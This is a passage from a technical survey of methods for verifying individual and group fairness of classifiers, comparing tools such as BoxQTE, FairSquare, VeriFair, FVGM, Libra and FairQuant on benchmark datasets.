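Zhao and colleagues tested boosted ensembles of 50 trees, each with up to three questions per path. As a baseline, they built CegarQuant, which applies the split-and-recheck loop of DeepGemini and FairQuant to any model whose regions a solver can check. Its best version for exact counterparts cuts regions at thresholds taken from the trees. Both tools had ten minutes per test. The last column shows the most violations that any of four fairness testing tools found in an hour.

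| Data | Protected attribute | Unfair share | BoxQTE | CegarQuant | Best testing tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Age | 0.36% | 26 s | 50 s | 94,328 |
| Census income | Race | 0 | under 0.1 s | under 0.1 s | 0 |
| Census income | Sex | 0 | under 0.1 s | under 0.1 s | 0 |
| Bank marketing | Age | 8.17% | 102 s | 63 s | 155,892 |
| COMPAS | Race | 2.85% | 34 s | 11 s | 15,754 |
| COMPAS | Sex | 1.46% | 34 s | 5 s | 3,793 |
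| German credit | Age | 0.04% | 27 s | 44 s | 1,930 |
| German credit | Sex | 2.19% | 31 s | unfinished | 142,362 |
| Law students | Race | 0.09% | 226 s | 312 s | 18,481 |
| Law students | Sex | 0 | under 0.1 s | under 0.1 s | 0 |

(For COMPAS and the law students, the paper's table of unfair shares lists age instead of race, but its running times match the race tests.)

In three of the ten tests, BoxQTE proved fairness for the whole domain. These proofs took little time, probably because the trees never use the protected attribute. In the other seven tests, BoxQTE measured the exact share of the domain that was unfair, which was small.

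CegarQuant with cuts at the trees' thresholds finished nine of the ten tests and was faster than BoxQTE on three. For exact counterparts, much of the benefit therefore comes from cutting at those thresholds. BoxQTE's advantage is much clearer for ε-fairness. With a tolerance of 10% of each numerical attribute's range, it finished all ten tests in 43 to 557 seconds, while no version of CegarQuant finished any.

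The bank data also show the effect of a missing bound. A version of CegarQuant that mixes threshold cuts with random ones ran out of time with a gap of 0.08 between its bounds, which matches the true unfair share of 8.17%. It had apparently certified almost everything that was fair but could not establish that the rest was unfair.

The testing tools were slower than BoxQTE and missed more violations. After measuring the unfair regions, BoxQTE can draw as many violations from them as a developer wants. On the German credit data with age as the protected attribute, it produced nearly a million in 32 seconds, whereas the best testing tool found 1,930 in an hour. The comparison is uneven because the testing tools only query the model, while BoxQTE reads its trees and so can't be used by an outside auditor without access to them.

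### Fair regions as readable conditions

A list of thousands of boxes is hard for a person to use. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers*, instead describe the fair part of the domain with short conditions. Their method works in three steps:

1. Compute a set of boxes that contains everyone who has a counterpart with a different label, and perhaps other people too.
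2. Try each single limit, such as "age below 50", and keep it as a fairness condition if it doesn't overlap with any of those boxes.
3. Combine the limits that failed into conditions with two parts, then three and so on, and test each in the same way.

For the three-tree loan model, the second step is enough. The model is fair wherever age is below 50 or income is at least 600, and unfair everywhere else in the domain.

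Every condition the search finds is a certificate, even if the search stops early. A full search finds conditions for everything outside the boxes from the first step, so the method is complete only if those boxes are exact. The published tool computes the boxes with an analysis that can over-approximate them.

Calzavara and colleagues tested random forests with sex as the protected attribute. For the largest ones, with 13 trees of depth six, they stopped after six rounds and measured how many people met at least one condition:

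| Data | People in the test data | Randomly generated people |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 99.4% | 76.5% |
| Health | 98.0% | 74.1% |
| German credit | 58.5% | 42.9% |

The conditions cover real people better than random ones, especially if an analyst reads only the most useful few. On the census data, ten conditions covered about 90% of the people in the test set who could get a certificate, but even 20 covered only about 30% of the random ones.

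The top condition for German credit applies to people who have no checking account, have savings on record and have no other installment plans. Within that group, changing a person's sex never changes the forest's credit rating. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that savings alone give the model enough information. The certificate doesn't prove this explanation, and the forest might give everyone in the group the same rating.

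### Linear and kernel classifiers

A linear classifier needs no boxes. Its score is w·x + b, so changing sex from 0 to 1 changes everyone's score by the same amount, the weight on sex. If that weight is positive, the people treated unfairly are exactly those whose score with sex = 0 is at most zero but greater than minus the weight. The model is fair only if the weight is zero or nobody in the domain has a score in that range.

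John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, also allow tolerances on the other attributes. They use an optimization solver to search for two similar people whose scores have opposite signs and who therefore get opposite labels. This method is sound and complete for linear classifiers. On each of four datasets, they found a counterexample in an ordinary linear model and proved that a second model, trained with the protected attributes set to zero, was fair. No run took more than four minutes.

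Kernel classifiers, which score a person by similarity to stored training examples, have curved boundaries. John and colleagues' methods are incomplete for these classifiers and could not decide four of eight models with polynomial kernels. Two of those four were fair because their training data had the protected attribute set to zero, which removes it from the similarity formula, but the verifier could not prove it. Setting the attribute to zero did not make two models with a radial kernel fair. That kernel measures the distance between people, which a new applicant's race still affects, and the verifier found counterexamples in both models. John and colleagues suggest tightening the input limits to find fair regions, but report no experiments on this.

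### The number of path combinations

An ensemble of B trees with depth d has up to 2^(d·B) path combinations, as *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) calculates:

| Trees | Depth | Path combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 6 | 3 × 10²³ |
| 50 | 3 | 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 100 | 6 | 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ |

Most of these boxes are empty. VoTE, the tool presented in the 2019 paper, discards contradictory combinations early and lists the rest. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) argues that the number of remaining boxes still grows exponentially. The second row of the table gives the size of BoxQTE's test models. With 50 trees of depth three, the ensemble has at most 350 thresholds. Spread evenly over the 13 attributes of the census data, they would divide the domain into at most about 6 × 10¹⁸ cells. BoxQTE finished in minutes, so the real number of boxes must have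 been far smaller. Zhao and colleagues still name scalability as the main limit, because the work grows with the number of pairs of boxes. Larger ensembles were not significantly more accurate on their five datasets, so the limit may matter less for data of this kind.

Naik and colleagues estimate how many cells are unfair instead of listing boxes. Their tool, XCount, fixes two values of the protected attribute at a time, which removes many branches from the trees. It then builds a compact diagram of the difference between the two scores and samples from the cells where that difference is large. With their settings, the estimate has at least a 90% chance of being within 10% of the true count. To satisfy the 1% rule with that confidence, a model would need an estimate of 0.9% or less.

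XCount's count is less direct evidence of unfairness than BoxQTE's share. XCount gives every cell equal weight, however few people the cell could contain, and it looks for a large change in score rather than a change of label. In the tests, it also compared only cells on either side of a single threshold. On ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths from three to six, XCount finished 1,552 of 3,194 problems within 30 minutes each, compared with 721 for the best general-purpose counting tool. It finished fewer than half of the problems on ensembles with more than 400 thresholds.

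## Probabilistic and statistical guarantees about a population

Most certified shares, like XCount's counts, are not weighted by how common each combination of attributes is, although real applicants are concentrated in some parts of the input domain and almost absent from others.

### Shares of the domain and shares of the applicants

Suppose a verifier certifies the lender's whole domain except for applicants without a degree who have middling incomes, from 45 to 64 at education 0 and from 45 to 59 at education 1 and 2. The excluded boxes contain 200 of the 2,000 pairs, so the certified share is 90%. But people with much lower incomes may rarely apply for a loan, and people with much higher ones may not need it:

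| Part of the domain | Share of domain | Share of applicants | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree, any income | 40.0% | 25% | Yes |
| No degree, low income | 26.4% | 25% | Yes |
| No degree, middling income | 10.0% | 40% | No |
| No degree, high income | 23.6% | 10% | Yes |

Only 60% of the applicants fall in certified regions. To calculate this figure, a verifier needs a population model, which is a probability distribution over the people who might apply. It then adds up probabilities instead of volumes:

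p = Σ Pr(x ∈ R), over all certified regions R that don't overlap

If the attributes are continuous and independent of each other, the probability of a box is a simple product,

Pr(x ∈ R) = Π [Fᵢ(uᵢ) − Fᵢ(lᵢ)]

where Fᵢ(t) is the share of people whose attribute i is at most t. Income and education are not independent in practice, so the product can be far off. A simpler way is to take a random sample of applicants and count how many fall in certified regions.

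In *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification*, Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues measured how much volume-based and population-based measures of unfairness differ on trained networks. They compare the exact regions where a network accepts members of each of two racial groups. The volumetric difference measures the mismatch between these regions, giving every combination of attributes equal weight. The weighted difference is the sum of two shares, one for each group, of people the network accepts but would refuse if their race were different.

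For four small networks trained on the Adult census data, the average mismatch was 29% by volume but 3.9% when weighted by people. For four networks trained on COMPAS, it was 8.9% by volume and 15.5% by people, so the volume figure can be too high or too low. Volume was more useful for ranking networks. In 11 of 16 trials, each comparing four ways of training a network, the version with the smallest mismatch by volume also had the smallest mismatch by people.

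Weighting the regions by population is the computationally demanding part of this method, and it is approximate. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues divide the inputs into a grid and use one value of the population density in each cell. With ten bins per attribute, eleven continuous attributes would need 10¹¹ cells, and the Adult networks had only three continuous attributes. The regions are exact, but the percentages of people are estimates that also depend on a density fitted to data.

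### At most 1 − p of the population

Let S be the union of all certified regions, and let D be the set of people who have at least one counterpart with a different label. No member of D can be in S, because a certificate rules that out. Therefore

Pr(D) ≤ 1 − Pr(S) = 1 − p

If certified regions contain a fraction p of the population, the label could change with the protected attribute for at most 1 − p of people. For the lender's applicants, this limit is 40%. Using the certified share of the domain instead of p would give 10%, which could be too low. Of the 200 uncertified pairs, 96 are unfair, so if the applicants in those boxes are evenly spread, the decision depends on sex for 48% of them, or 19.2% of all applicants.

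An auditor with access to random applicants can also estimate Pr(D) without any proof by running the classifier on each person and their counterparts. If none of 299 applicants has a counterpart with a different label, Pr(D) is below 1% with 95% confidence, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is less than 0.05. This takes far less computation than a certificate. But if the lender starts advertising to students, the auditor has to test a new sample, whereas the certified regions stay certified and only p changes. The test also doesn't identify a group of people for whom the classifier is guaranteed to be fair.

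### Unequal approval rates under a rule that ignores sex

The limit of 1 − p does not apply to group fairness. When a lender approves everyone with an income above 50, regardless of sex, one certificate covers the whole domain, so p = 1 and nobody's label can change with their sex. But if incomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 and a mean of 55 for men and 45 for women, the lender approves 69% of the men and 31% of the women. If every man earned more than 50 and every woman less, the gap in approval rates would be 100 percentage points, and p would still be 1.

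Splitting the gap into two parts shows what a certificate does limit. Write M(men) for the approval rate of men under the rule that the classifier applies to men, W(men) for their approval rate if the classifier treated them as women, and W(women) for the approval rate of women. Then

M(men) − W(women) = [M(men) − W(men)] + [W(men) − W(women)]

The difference in the first bracket comes from sex itself and is at most the share of men outside the certified regions. The difference in the second bracket comes from applying one rule to two populations that differ in income, education and so on, and a certificate of individual fairness does not limit it.

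The COMPAS networks show the same split in practice. When Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues shuffled the race column in the training data, the average weighted difference on the small networks fell from 15.5% to 2.9%, which means few decisions still depended directly on race. But a measure they call net preference fell only from 38% to 22%. They describe it as the difference in acceptance when one group's rule is applied to both groups, like the second bracket, but their printed formula uses each group's own rule, which would make it the ordinary gap in acceptance rates. Under either definition, a large gap remained after most of the direct effect was gone.

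### FairSquare's weighted boxes

To prove anything about approval rates, a verifier needs the population model as an input. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Program Bias*, built FairSquare to check conditions such as

Pr(hired | minority) / Pr(hired | majority) > 1 − c

where c is the shortfall that the user is willing to allow. The population model is a short program that generates random people. In their main example, it draws an ethnicity, a college rank and years of experience, then moves minority applicants five places down the college ranking. The hiring rule accepts anyone from a top-five college, and anyone whose experience minus college rank is above −5. It never reads ethnicity.

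FairSquare works out each probability in the ratio as follows:

1. It joins the population program and the hiring rule into one formula that describes every random draw leading to, say, a majority applicant who gets the job.
2. It asks the solver Z3 for a box of draws that lies entirely inside this region, and computes the box's probability with the product formula.
3. It excludes that box and asks for another. The running total is a lower bound on the probability.
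4. It does the same for all the other draws, which gives an upper bound.

The product is valid here because the original draws are independent, and the program creates the correlations afterwards. FairSquare stops when its bounds place the ratio on one side of the threshold. It proved that the hiring rule fails for c = 0.1. Albarghouthi and colleagues then multiplied experience by five so that college rank mattered less, and FairSquare proved that the revised rule passes.

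These answers are certain, provided the population model is right. The tool uses exact fractions and rounds the probabilities down, so a lower bound stays a lower bound (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017). Given enough time, it settles every question except one where a probability exactly equals its threshold. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) points out that an outsider can check the result without trusting the solver, by confirming that the boxes lie in the right region and adding up their probabilities.

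Computing volumes is very hard in general, and FairSquare handled only small models. Its benchmark combined 13 programs that predict income with three population models, for a total of 39 problems. FairSquare solved 32 of them within 15 minutes each, proving 21 fair and 11 unfair. It failed on all three problems with the largest network, which had three inputs and two hidden neurons.

FairSquare's verdicts depended heavily on the population model. When all attributes were independent, every program it reached a verdict on was fair. When attributes were correlated, six of the same programs were unfair, including three decision trees that did not use sex as an input.

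Later methods improve on parts of FairSquare. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) reports solving four more of the neural network problems than FairSquare within the same time limit. On the problems that both tools solved, the median time fell from 44 seconds to 4. *Enhancing SMT-based Weighted Model Integration by Structure Awareness* (2023) presents a method that estimates the fairness ratio instead of comparing it with a threshold, but with no statistical guarantee on the estimate's error.

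### How many samples a given error needs

An auditor can also estimate an approval rate by drawing n random people and counting how many the classifier approves. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the estimate is off by more than t:

Pr(|estimate − true rate| > t) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to an acceptable error probability δ gives the sample size

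n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

Estimating a rate to within one percentage point (t = 0.01) with 95% confidence takes n = 18,445 samples. The formula doesn't depend on the classifier's size, so a network with millions of neurons needs no more samples than the lender's single neuron. To estimate the gap between two groups to within one point, the auditor can estimate each group's rate to within half a point and split δ equally between the two estimates, which takes 87,641 people per group.

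The same formula applies to p. If 6,000 of 10,000 random applicants fall in certified regions, p is between 58.6% and 61.4% with 95% confidence. The upper limit on the share of people whose label could change with sex therefore rises from 40% to 41.4%.

Hoeffding's inequality requires the auditor to fix n in advance. Someone who checks the result after every batch and stops when it looks clear has many chances to be misled, so the stated confidence no longer holds. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, solve this with a formula for the error that remains valid whenever the sampling stops:

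t(δ, n) = √( [0.6·ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + (5/9)·ln(24/δ)] / n )

The freedom to stop at any time costs extra samples, though relatively fewer when δ is tiny:

| Error probability δ | Samples for a 1-point error, n fixed in advance | Samples for a 1-point error, stopping at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18,445 | about 63,000 |
| 1% | 26,492 | about 72,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 118,595 | about 175,000 |

### VeriFair

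Bastani and colleagues use this formula in VeriFair. The tool samples people from each group, estimates the approval rates and combines their errors into an error for the ratio. It stops once the whole range of possible ratios is on one side of the threshold. The answer is correct with probability at least 1 − δ.

Their example is a simpler hiring rule, which accepts anyone from a top-five college or with more than five years' experience. In the population model, men average 15 years' experience and women 10, both with a standard deviation of 5, and college ranks have the same distribution for both sexes. The rule ignores sex, yet accepts 97.8% of men and 84.5% of women, a ratio of 0.864. That passes the "80% rule", a US guideline on hiring discrimination. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, VeriFair's formulas require about 17,000 people of each sex to establish this. They would require about 3.8 million if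 the required ratio were 0.86, and if the required ratio were exactly the true ratio, the tool might never stop.

VeriFair settled each of FairSquare's 39 problems in under 200 seconds. Bastani and colleagues also used it to check whether a network that recognizes sketches of dogs works as well on sketches from other countries as on sketches from the United States. A second network generated the sketches, and the two networks together had about 16 million parameters. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰ and an allowed shortfall of 15%, VeriFair took 28,000 samples and about ten minutes.

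The true shortfall was about 41%, so the recognizer was far from passing. When Bastani and colleagues set the allowed shortfall to 40%, the run took 84 hours, and at 41% it was still undecided after 96 hours. All the sketches in these tests came from the generator, so the error probability of 10⁻¹⁰ accounts for sampling error but not for differences between the generated sketches and what people draw.

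VeriFair uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so an outside auditor can run it without the weights. Bastani and colleagues suggest that it could run on real applicants as they arrive, which would remove the need for a population model. However, an unfair classifier would stay in use until enough people had applied for VeriFair to detect the unfairness.

### Attributes that depend on each other

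In *Justicia*, Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2021) return to exact calculation. They write the classifier as a formula of true-or-false conditions, each with a known probability, and use a solver to compute the probability that the whole formula is true. If the formula is true when the classifier approves someone, this probability is the approval rate.

Their example is a decision tree for health insurance that reads fitness and income but not age. Fit people need an income of at least 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, and everyone else needs 0.69. The approval rate is

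Pr(fit)·Pr(income ≥ 0.29) + Pr(not fit)·Pr(income ≥ 0.69)

With probabilities for the whole population, the rate is 0.41·0.93 + 0.59·0.09 = 0.43 for every age group, so the tree is perfectly fair by this calculation. But older people in the example are richer and much less fit. With separate probabilities for each group, the rate is 0.82·0.88 + 0.18·0.01 = 0.72 for people under 40 and 0.01·0.99 + 0.99·0.18 = 0.19 for the rest (Ghosh and colleagues give 0.18), which makes the tree very unfair.

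Justicia's solver can also find the combination of protected attribute values, such as race, sex and age, with the highest or lowest approval rate, so the user doesn't have to list them all. However, the method as described treats the other attributes as independent of each other within each group.

Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models*, remove that restriction for linear classifiers. Their tool, FVGM, represents the dependencies as a Bayesian network, a diagram of which attributes influence which others and how strongly. One of their examples approves a person if

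P + Q + R − S ≥ 2

where each attribute is 0 or 1 and P is protected. FVGM goes through the attributes one at a time and keeps track only of the total still needed. Someone with Q = 1 and R = 0 needs the same remaining total as someone with Q = 0 and R = 1, so FVGM solves that case once. If Q, R and S are independent and equal 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, the approval rate is 0.55 for P = 1 and 0.14 for P = 0. If Q is more common among people with P = 1 (0.6 against 0.3), the rates become 0.65 and 0.11.

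FVGM's running time grows with the size of the weights when the attributes are independent, but exponentially with the number of attributes in the Bayesian network. FVGM sorts continuous attributes into at most ten bins and rounds the weights to whole numbers, so its calculation is exact only for this simplified classifier.

With a limit of 15 minutes per problem, FVGM solved all 100 test problems on real data, VeriFair more than 90, Justicia about 80 and FairSquare at most five. Ghosh and colleagues also compared the tools' accuracy on synthetic populations for which they could calculate the true answer. With five attributes and one type of linear classifier, the least favored group's approval rate was on average 0.089 times that of the most favored group. FVGM's estimate was 0.094, and the other three tools' estimates were at least 0.233.

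Ghosh and colleagues attribute those errors to ignored correlations. VeriFair can sample from any population model, including one with correlations, so its error presumably came from the model it received. If that model is wrong, VeriFair's answer can be far from the truth even when its formula for the sampling error is correct.

### Three kinds of guarantee

| Guarantee | Example | What it assumes about the population | Chance of a wrong answer if the assumption holds |
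|---|---|---|---|
| Certain for every input in a region | FairQuant | Nothing | None |
| Certain for an assumed distribution | FairSquare | The population model is right | None |
| True with probability 1 − δ | VeriFair | The samples are random draws from the population | At most δ |

The number of samples needed grows slowly as δ shrinks. Reducing δ from 5% to 10⁻¹⁰ multiplies the samples in the stop-at-any-time column by less than three. But drawing more samples from a population model does not correct errors in the model. When the population is in dispute, repeating the analysis with several plausible models is therefore more useful than reducing δ further. A region certificate avoids the dispute, but only for questions about counterparts.

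*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's output meets a safety condition. It samples inputs to find roughly where safe ones border unsafe ones, then fits regression trees to the samples to divide the input space. As in BoxQTE, regions proved safe raise the lower bound and regions proved unsafe reduce the upper bound. The method refines the most probable regions first, where people are most likely to be. DeepGemini's merged network turns individual fairness into a safety condition, so in principle the same method could bound Pr(D) from above and below.

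*VeriFlow* (2024) instead restricts the proof to typical people. It trains a flow model, an invertible function that turns simple random noise into realistic records. The most typical records correspond to a simple set of noise values whose probability is known. A user could limit the verifier to, for example, the most typical 99% of the modeled population, leaving out implausible inputs. If the verifier proved individual fairness for everyone in that set, p would be 99% under the flow model, and at most 1% of the modeled population could have a counterpart with a different label.

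## Experiments on region size, network size and computing budget

Verifying fairness on part of the domain should take less computation than verifying it on the whole domain, and should leave less undecided. Urban and colleagues tested this with Libra on networks trained on the Adult census data. They kept each network fixed and analyzed six nested regions, from the whole domain down to about 1/11,000 of it.

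### The same network on smaller and smaller regions

Each cell gives the share of the region that Libra finished analyzing with its symbolic bounds, and the time the analysis took on 12 processor cores.

| Region | Share of domain | 20 neurons | 80 neurons | 320 neurons | 1,280 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyone | 100% | 99.9%, 1 h 29 min | 61.4%, 10 h 25 min | 24.3%, 9 h 42 min | none in 13 h |
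| B: A, aged 53 or under | 50% | 99.99%, 1 h 1 min | 76.6%, over 13 h | 46.1%, 7 h 26 min | none in 13 h |
| C: B, white | 8.3% | 100%, 18 min | 95.5%, over 13 h | 88.3%, 1 h 37 min | none in 13 h |
| D: C, private sector | 1.0% | 100%, 5 min | 99.3%, 4 min | 98.2%, 21 min | 98.7%, 3 h 32 min |
| E: D, single | 0.1% | 100%, 3 min | 99.8%, 3 min | 99.6%, 7 min | 99.7%, 52 min |
| F: E, blue-collar | 0.009% | 100%, 3 min | 99.96%, 3 min | 99.9%, 4 min | 99.9%, 25 min |

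(The numbers of categories listed with the queries would make region D about 4% of the domain, but the regions are nested either way.)

On the 80-neuron network, Libra covered 99.3% of region D in under four minutes, but only 61.4% of the whole domain in more than ten hours. In region F, increasing the network from 20 to 320 neurons added half a minute. Urban and colleagues conclude that region size affects performance more than network size does.

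For running time the table supports them. Coverage is less clear, because the regions differ in more than size. Libra could cut attributes down to the same minimum width in every run, a quarter of the full range, and for a given network it accepted the same number of unstable neurons per region. All six runs on the 320-neuron network also finished within the time limit. What they left out was therefore too complicated for Libra's limits, and more hours would not have helped. If Libra covered the shared part equally well in each pair of runs, subtraction gives the coverage of the people who dropped out at each step:

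| Step | Coverage of the people kept | Coverage of the people dropped |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 46% (53 or under) | 2.5% (over 53) |
| B to C | 88% (white) | 38% (all others) |
| C to D | 98% (private sector) | 87% (all others) |

The two halves of the domain on either side of age 53 are equally large, yet Libra covered almost none of the older half. Each of the first three steps to a smaller region also led to an easier one, probably because few single blue-collar workers under 54 earn more than $50,000, so a network may well never predict a high income for any of them. On the 320-neuron network, everybody in any given box that Libra finished got the same label, and the slower backward pass never ran. With plain intervals instead of symbolic bounds, Libra covered exactly the same share of region D, 97.917%, for 80, 320 and 1,280 neurons. A better test would compare many regions of equal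 size from different parts of the domain, but Urban and colleagues report only this one chain.

In the 2026 results of Tumlin and colleagues, who used star sets on two small census networks, enlarging the region also slowed verification more on the larger network. When only the protected attribute could change, a check took 0.78 seconds per person on the network with 24 neurons in two layers and 0.72 seconds on the one with 50 neurons in a single layer. At a tolerance of 0.03 the times were 1.4 and 10 seconds, and at 0.10 they were 5.5 and 99 seconds, an 18-fold difference. Certified shares can't be compared across these tolerances in the same way, because a larger tolerance also makes the fairness requirement stricter.

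### Network size and Libra's two limits

In another experiment, Urban and colleagues kept the query on the whole census domain and varied the network. Libra could halve each attribute's range but not divide it further (L = 0.5). They tried several values of U, the maximum number of unstable neurons that the backward pass accepts.

| Hidden neurons | Layers × neurons | Coverage and time, U = 4 | Coverage and time, U = 10 |
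|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 5 | 95.1%, 19 min | 100%, 56 min |
| 12 | 4 × 3 | 72.3%, 24 min | 99.1%, 1 h 14 min |
| 20 | 4 × 5 | 51.0%, 15 min | 89.3%, over 13 h |
| 40 | 4 × 10 | 34.6%, 7 min | 37.2%, 11 h 32 min |
| 45 | 9 × 5 | 42.0%, 10 min | 49.6%, 3 h 23 min |

Coverage falls quickly as networks grow, but it depends on more than the number of neurons. Libra achieved higher coverage on a network with 45 neurons in nine narrow layers than on one with 40 in four wider layers. On the 40-neuron network, raising U from 4 to 10 increased coverage by less than three percentage points and took eleven more hours.

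A looser limit can also save time. On the 12-neuron network, raising U from 4 to 6 increased coverage from 72.3% to 98.5% and cut the running time from 24 minutes to 21. Libra stopped cutting earlier, so it sent 195 regions through the backward pass instead of 559. The time saving was larger on the 10-neuron network with the DeepPoly bounds. With U = 8, Libra divided the domain into 1,170 regions and took eight hours. With U = 10, it accepted the whole domain as a single region and finished in 57 minutes. Dividing the domain therefore made this proof slower, which can happen when the network is small enough to analyze whole.

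Urban and colleagues tried more combinations on a 20-neuron network for a Japanese credit dataset. With interval bounds and a minimum width of an eighth of the range, raising U from 4 to 10 increased coverage from 97.1% to 100% and cut the time from 3 hours 34 minutes to 1 hour 40 minutes. The number of completed regions fell from 12,449 to 428. Reducing the minimum width can also improve both coverage and running time. With DeepPoly and U = 10, lowering it from a half to an eighth raised coverage from 96.9% to 100% and cut the time from 44 minutes to 29.

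These times are noisy. Urban and colleagues repeated the experiment on four cores instead of 12, and with symbolic bounds one setting (L = 0.25, U = 4) took 30 minutes on four cores and 55 on 12. Raising U to 6 more than halved the time on 12 cores but increased it to 51 minutes on four. The interval result was more consistent, since raising U from 4 to 6 at a width of an eighth saved some time on both machines. Differences of a factor of two between single runs are weak evidence, and Urban and colleagues say that the best limits depend largely on the network.

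### Bias planted in credit data

To test whether Libra detects bias, Urban and colleagues planted some in the German credit data, with age as the protected attribute. They first made a fair version by keeping only the people with the most common age value, removing duplicates and contradictory records, and copying the remaining records for every other age value, so that no credit rating depended on age. In a second version, they gave bad ratings to randomly chosen people aged 60 and over who had asked for more than €1,000, until 20% of the records had a counterpart with a different rating. They trained eight networks on each version and used Libra to analyze the whole domain.

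For loans above €1,000, the median network trained on fair data was biased over 6.7% of the domain, and the median network trained on biased data over 23.4%. For smaller loans, the figures were 0.19% and 0.45% of the domain. Urban and colleagues interpret these as showing little bias, as intended. But small loans make up only 4% of the domain, so the medians are 4.75% and about 11% of the small-loan part. The bias deliberately added to the data for larger loans seems to have spread to smaller ones, for which the training data contained none.

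A similar test used COMPAS data with planted race bias. Among people under 25, the median race bias was about three times as high in the networks trained on the biased data as in the others. Age bias among men, which was not planted, hardly differed between the two sets.

Libra thus responds to the right attribute and finds the most bias where the data contain it. The test can't establish that the percentages are correct, since nobody knows the true amount of bias in a trained network. It is somewhat reassuring that Urban and colleagues tried three kinds of bounds in the forward pass and got identical medians on the credit data, with one exception. Libra's rough volume estimate can explain that exception, 6.63% instead of 6.72%. Individual networks varied widely. For large loans, the measured bias ranged from 2.2% to 15.0% after training on fair data and from 4.5% to 33.2% after training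 on biased data, so an auditor who measured 10% in one network could not tell which kind of data it was trained on.

### FairQuant and Fairify on 32 networks

In 2024 Kim and colleagues compared FairQuant with Fairify on Fairify's 25 networks and seven new ones for COMPAS. Each tool had 30 minutes per network on a machine with two processors and 4 GB of memory. FairQuant certified a larger share of the domain on all 32. On the original 25, its median certified share was 84%, compared with 0.03% for Fairify. FairQuant took less than 40 seconds on 27 of the 32 networks and eight minutes on the slowest. The neuron counts below include only hidden neurons, so they are lower than Biswas and Rajan's.

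| Network | Inputs | Neurons | Fairify: certified, time | FairQuant: certified, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM6 (bank marketing) | 16 | 18 | 69.4%, 12 min | 96.4%, 0.4 s |
| GC3 (German credit) | 20 | 9 | 3.0%, 8 min | 58.4%, 7 s |
| GC5 (German credit) | 20 | 124 | 0%, 30 min | 99.8%, 1 s |
| AC1 (census) | 13 | 24 | 0.03%, 32 min | 90.7%, 3 s |
| AC5 (census) | 13 | 128 | 0%, 33 min | 19.1%, 4 min |
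| compas-1 | 6 | 24 | 80.0%, 17 min | 97.3%, 0.01 s |
| compas-7 | 6 | 10,000 | out of memory | 97.6%, 101 s |

BM6 and GC3 are the most informative rows because Fairify worked through essentially its whole grid on both, so time was not the obstacle. On BM6 it found counterexamples in 30% of the regions and established nothing more about them. FairQuant divided the domain more finely and left only 3.6% undecided, so at least 27% of the domain is fair but lies in regions where Fairify stopped after finding one unfair pair. On GC3 Fairify found a counterexample in 194 of 201 regions, yet FairQuant certified more than half of the domain. This is better evidence for small regions than Libra's nested queries, since both tools had to cover the same people.

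On most census networks, the gap arises because Fairify got through only a few of its 16,000 regions in half an hour, and Kim and colleagues count every unprocessed region as undecided. Biswas and Rajan built Fairify to reach a verdict on the model, not to produce a certified share. For the COMPAS networks, Kim and colleagues gave Fairify a grid of only 20 regions to keep the number manageable, but this made each region larger and harder to settle in the 100 seconds allowed. *Correct-By-Construction* used a grid of 14,000 regions for COMPAS. Kim and colleagues report no run with a finer grid, so some of Fairify's zeros may come from the coarse one.

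FairQuant also found counterexamples in all 32 networks. In one of them, GC5, it found nine cases of age bias in about a second. Fairify had searched the same network for age bias for 30 minutes without finding any. Huang and colleagues had also found no counterexample in GC5 when they searched for sex bias alone or when they let both age and sex change, though the second search timed out.

### Ten thousand neurons on six inputs, 128 neurons on thirteen

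FairQuant decided the whole domain for compas-7, which has 10,000 neurons and six inputs, in 101 seconds. It left 81% of the domain undecided for AC5, which has 128 neurons and 13 inputs. These results suggest that the number of inputs matters far more than the number of neurons, as expected from the count of boundary cells.

The COMPAS result is weaker than it looks because the domain seems small enough to check exhaustively. On all seven COMPAS networks, the share of the domain that FairQuant proved unfair equals the number of counterexamples times 0.16%; on compas-7, for instance, 15 counterexamples correspond to 2.4%. Each counterexample accounts for one part in 625, which suggests that the domain contains only about 625 pairs of counterparts. Running the network on all of them would take 1,250 evaluations and settle the question without any proof, however many neurons the network has.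 The German credit data have hundreds of trillions of possible applicants, too many to check this way.

FairQuant's stopping rule also partly explains why 81% of AC5's domain was left undecided. From the fifteenth cut on, the tool abandons a region once sampling finds an unfair pair. It found 71,012 counterexamples in AC5, so the undecided share comes to about one 88,000th of the domain per counterexample, roughly the size of a region after 16 or 17 cuts. The rule could therefore account for nearly all of the undecided share. Kim and colleagues chose the limits of 15 and 20 cuts by hand and used them for every network. They expect deeper cutting to improve the results but report no such runs, although FairQuant still had 26 of its 30 minutes left on AC5.

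The other networks don't line up by number of inputs either:

| Data | Inputs | FairQuant's certified share |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6 | 97–98% |
| Census | 13 | 19–91% |
| Bank marketing | 16 | 84–96% |
| German credit | 20 | 33–99.8% |

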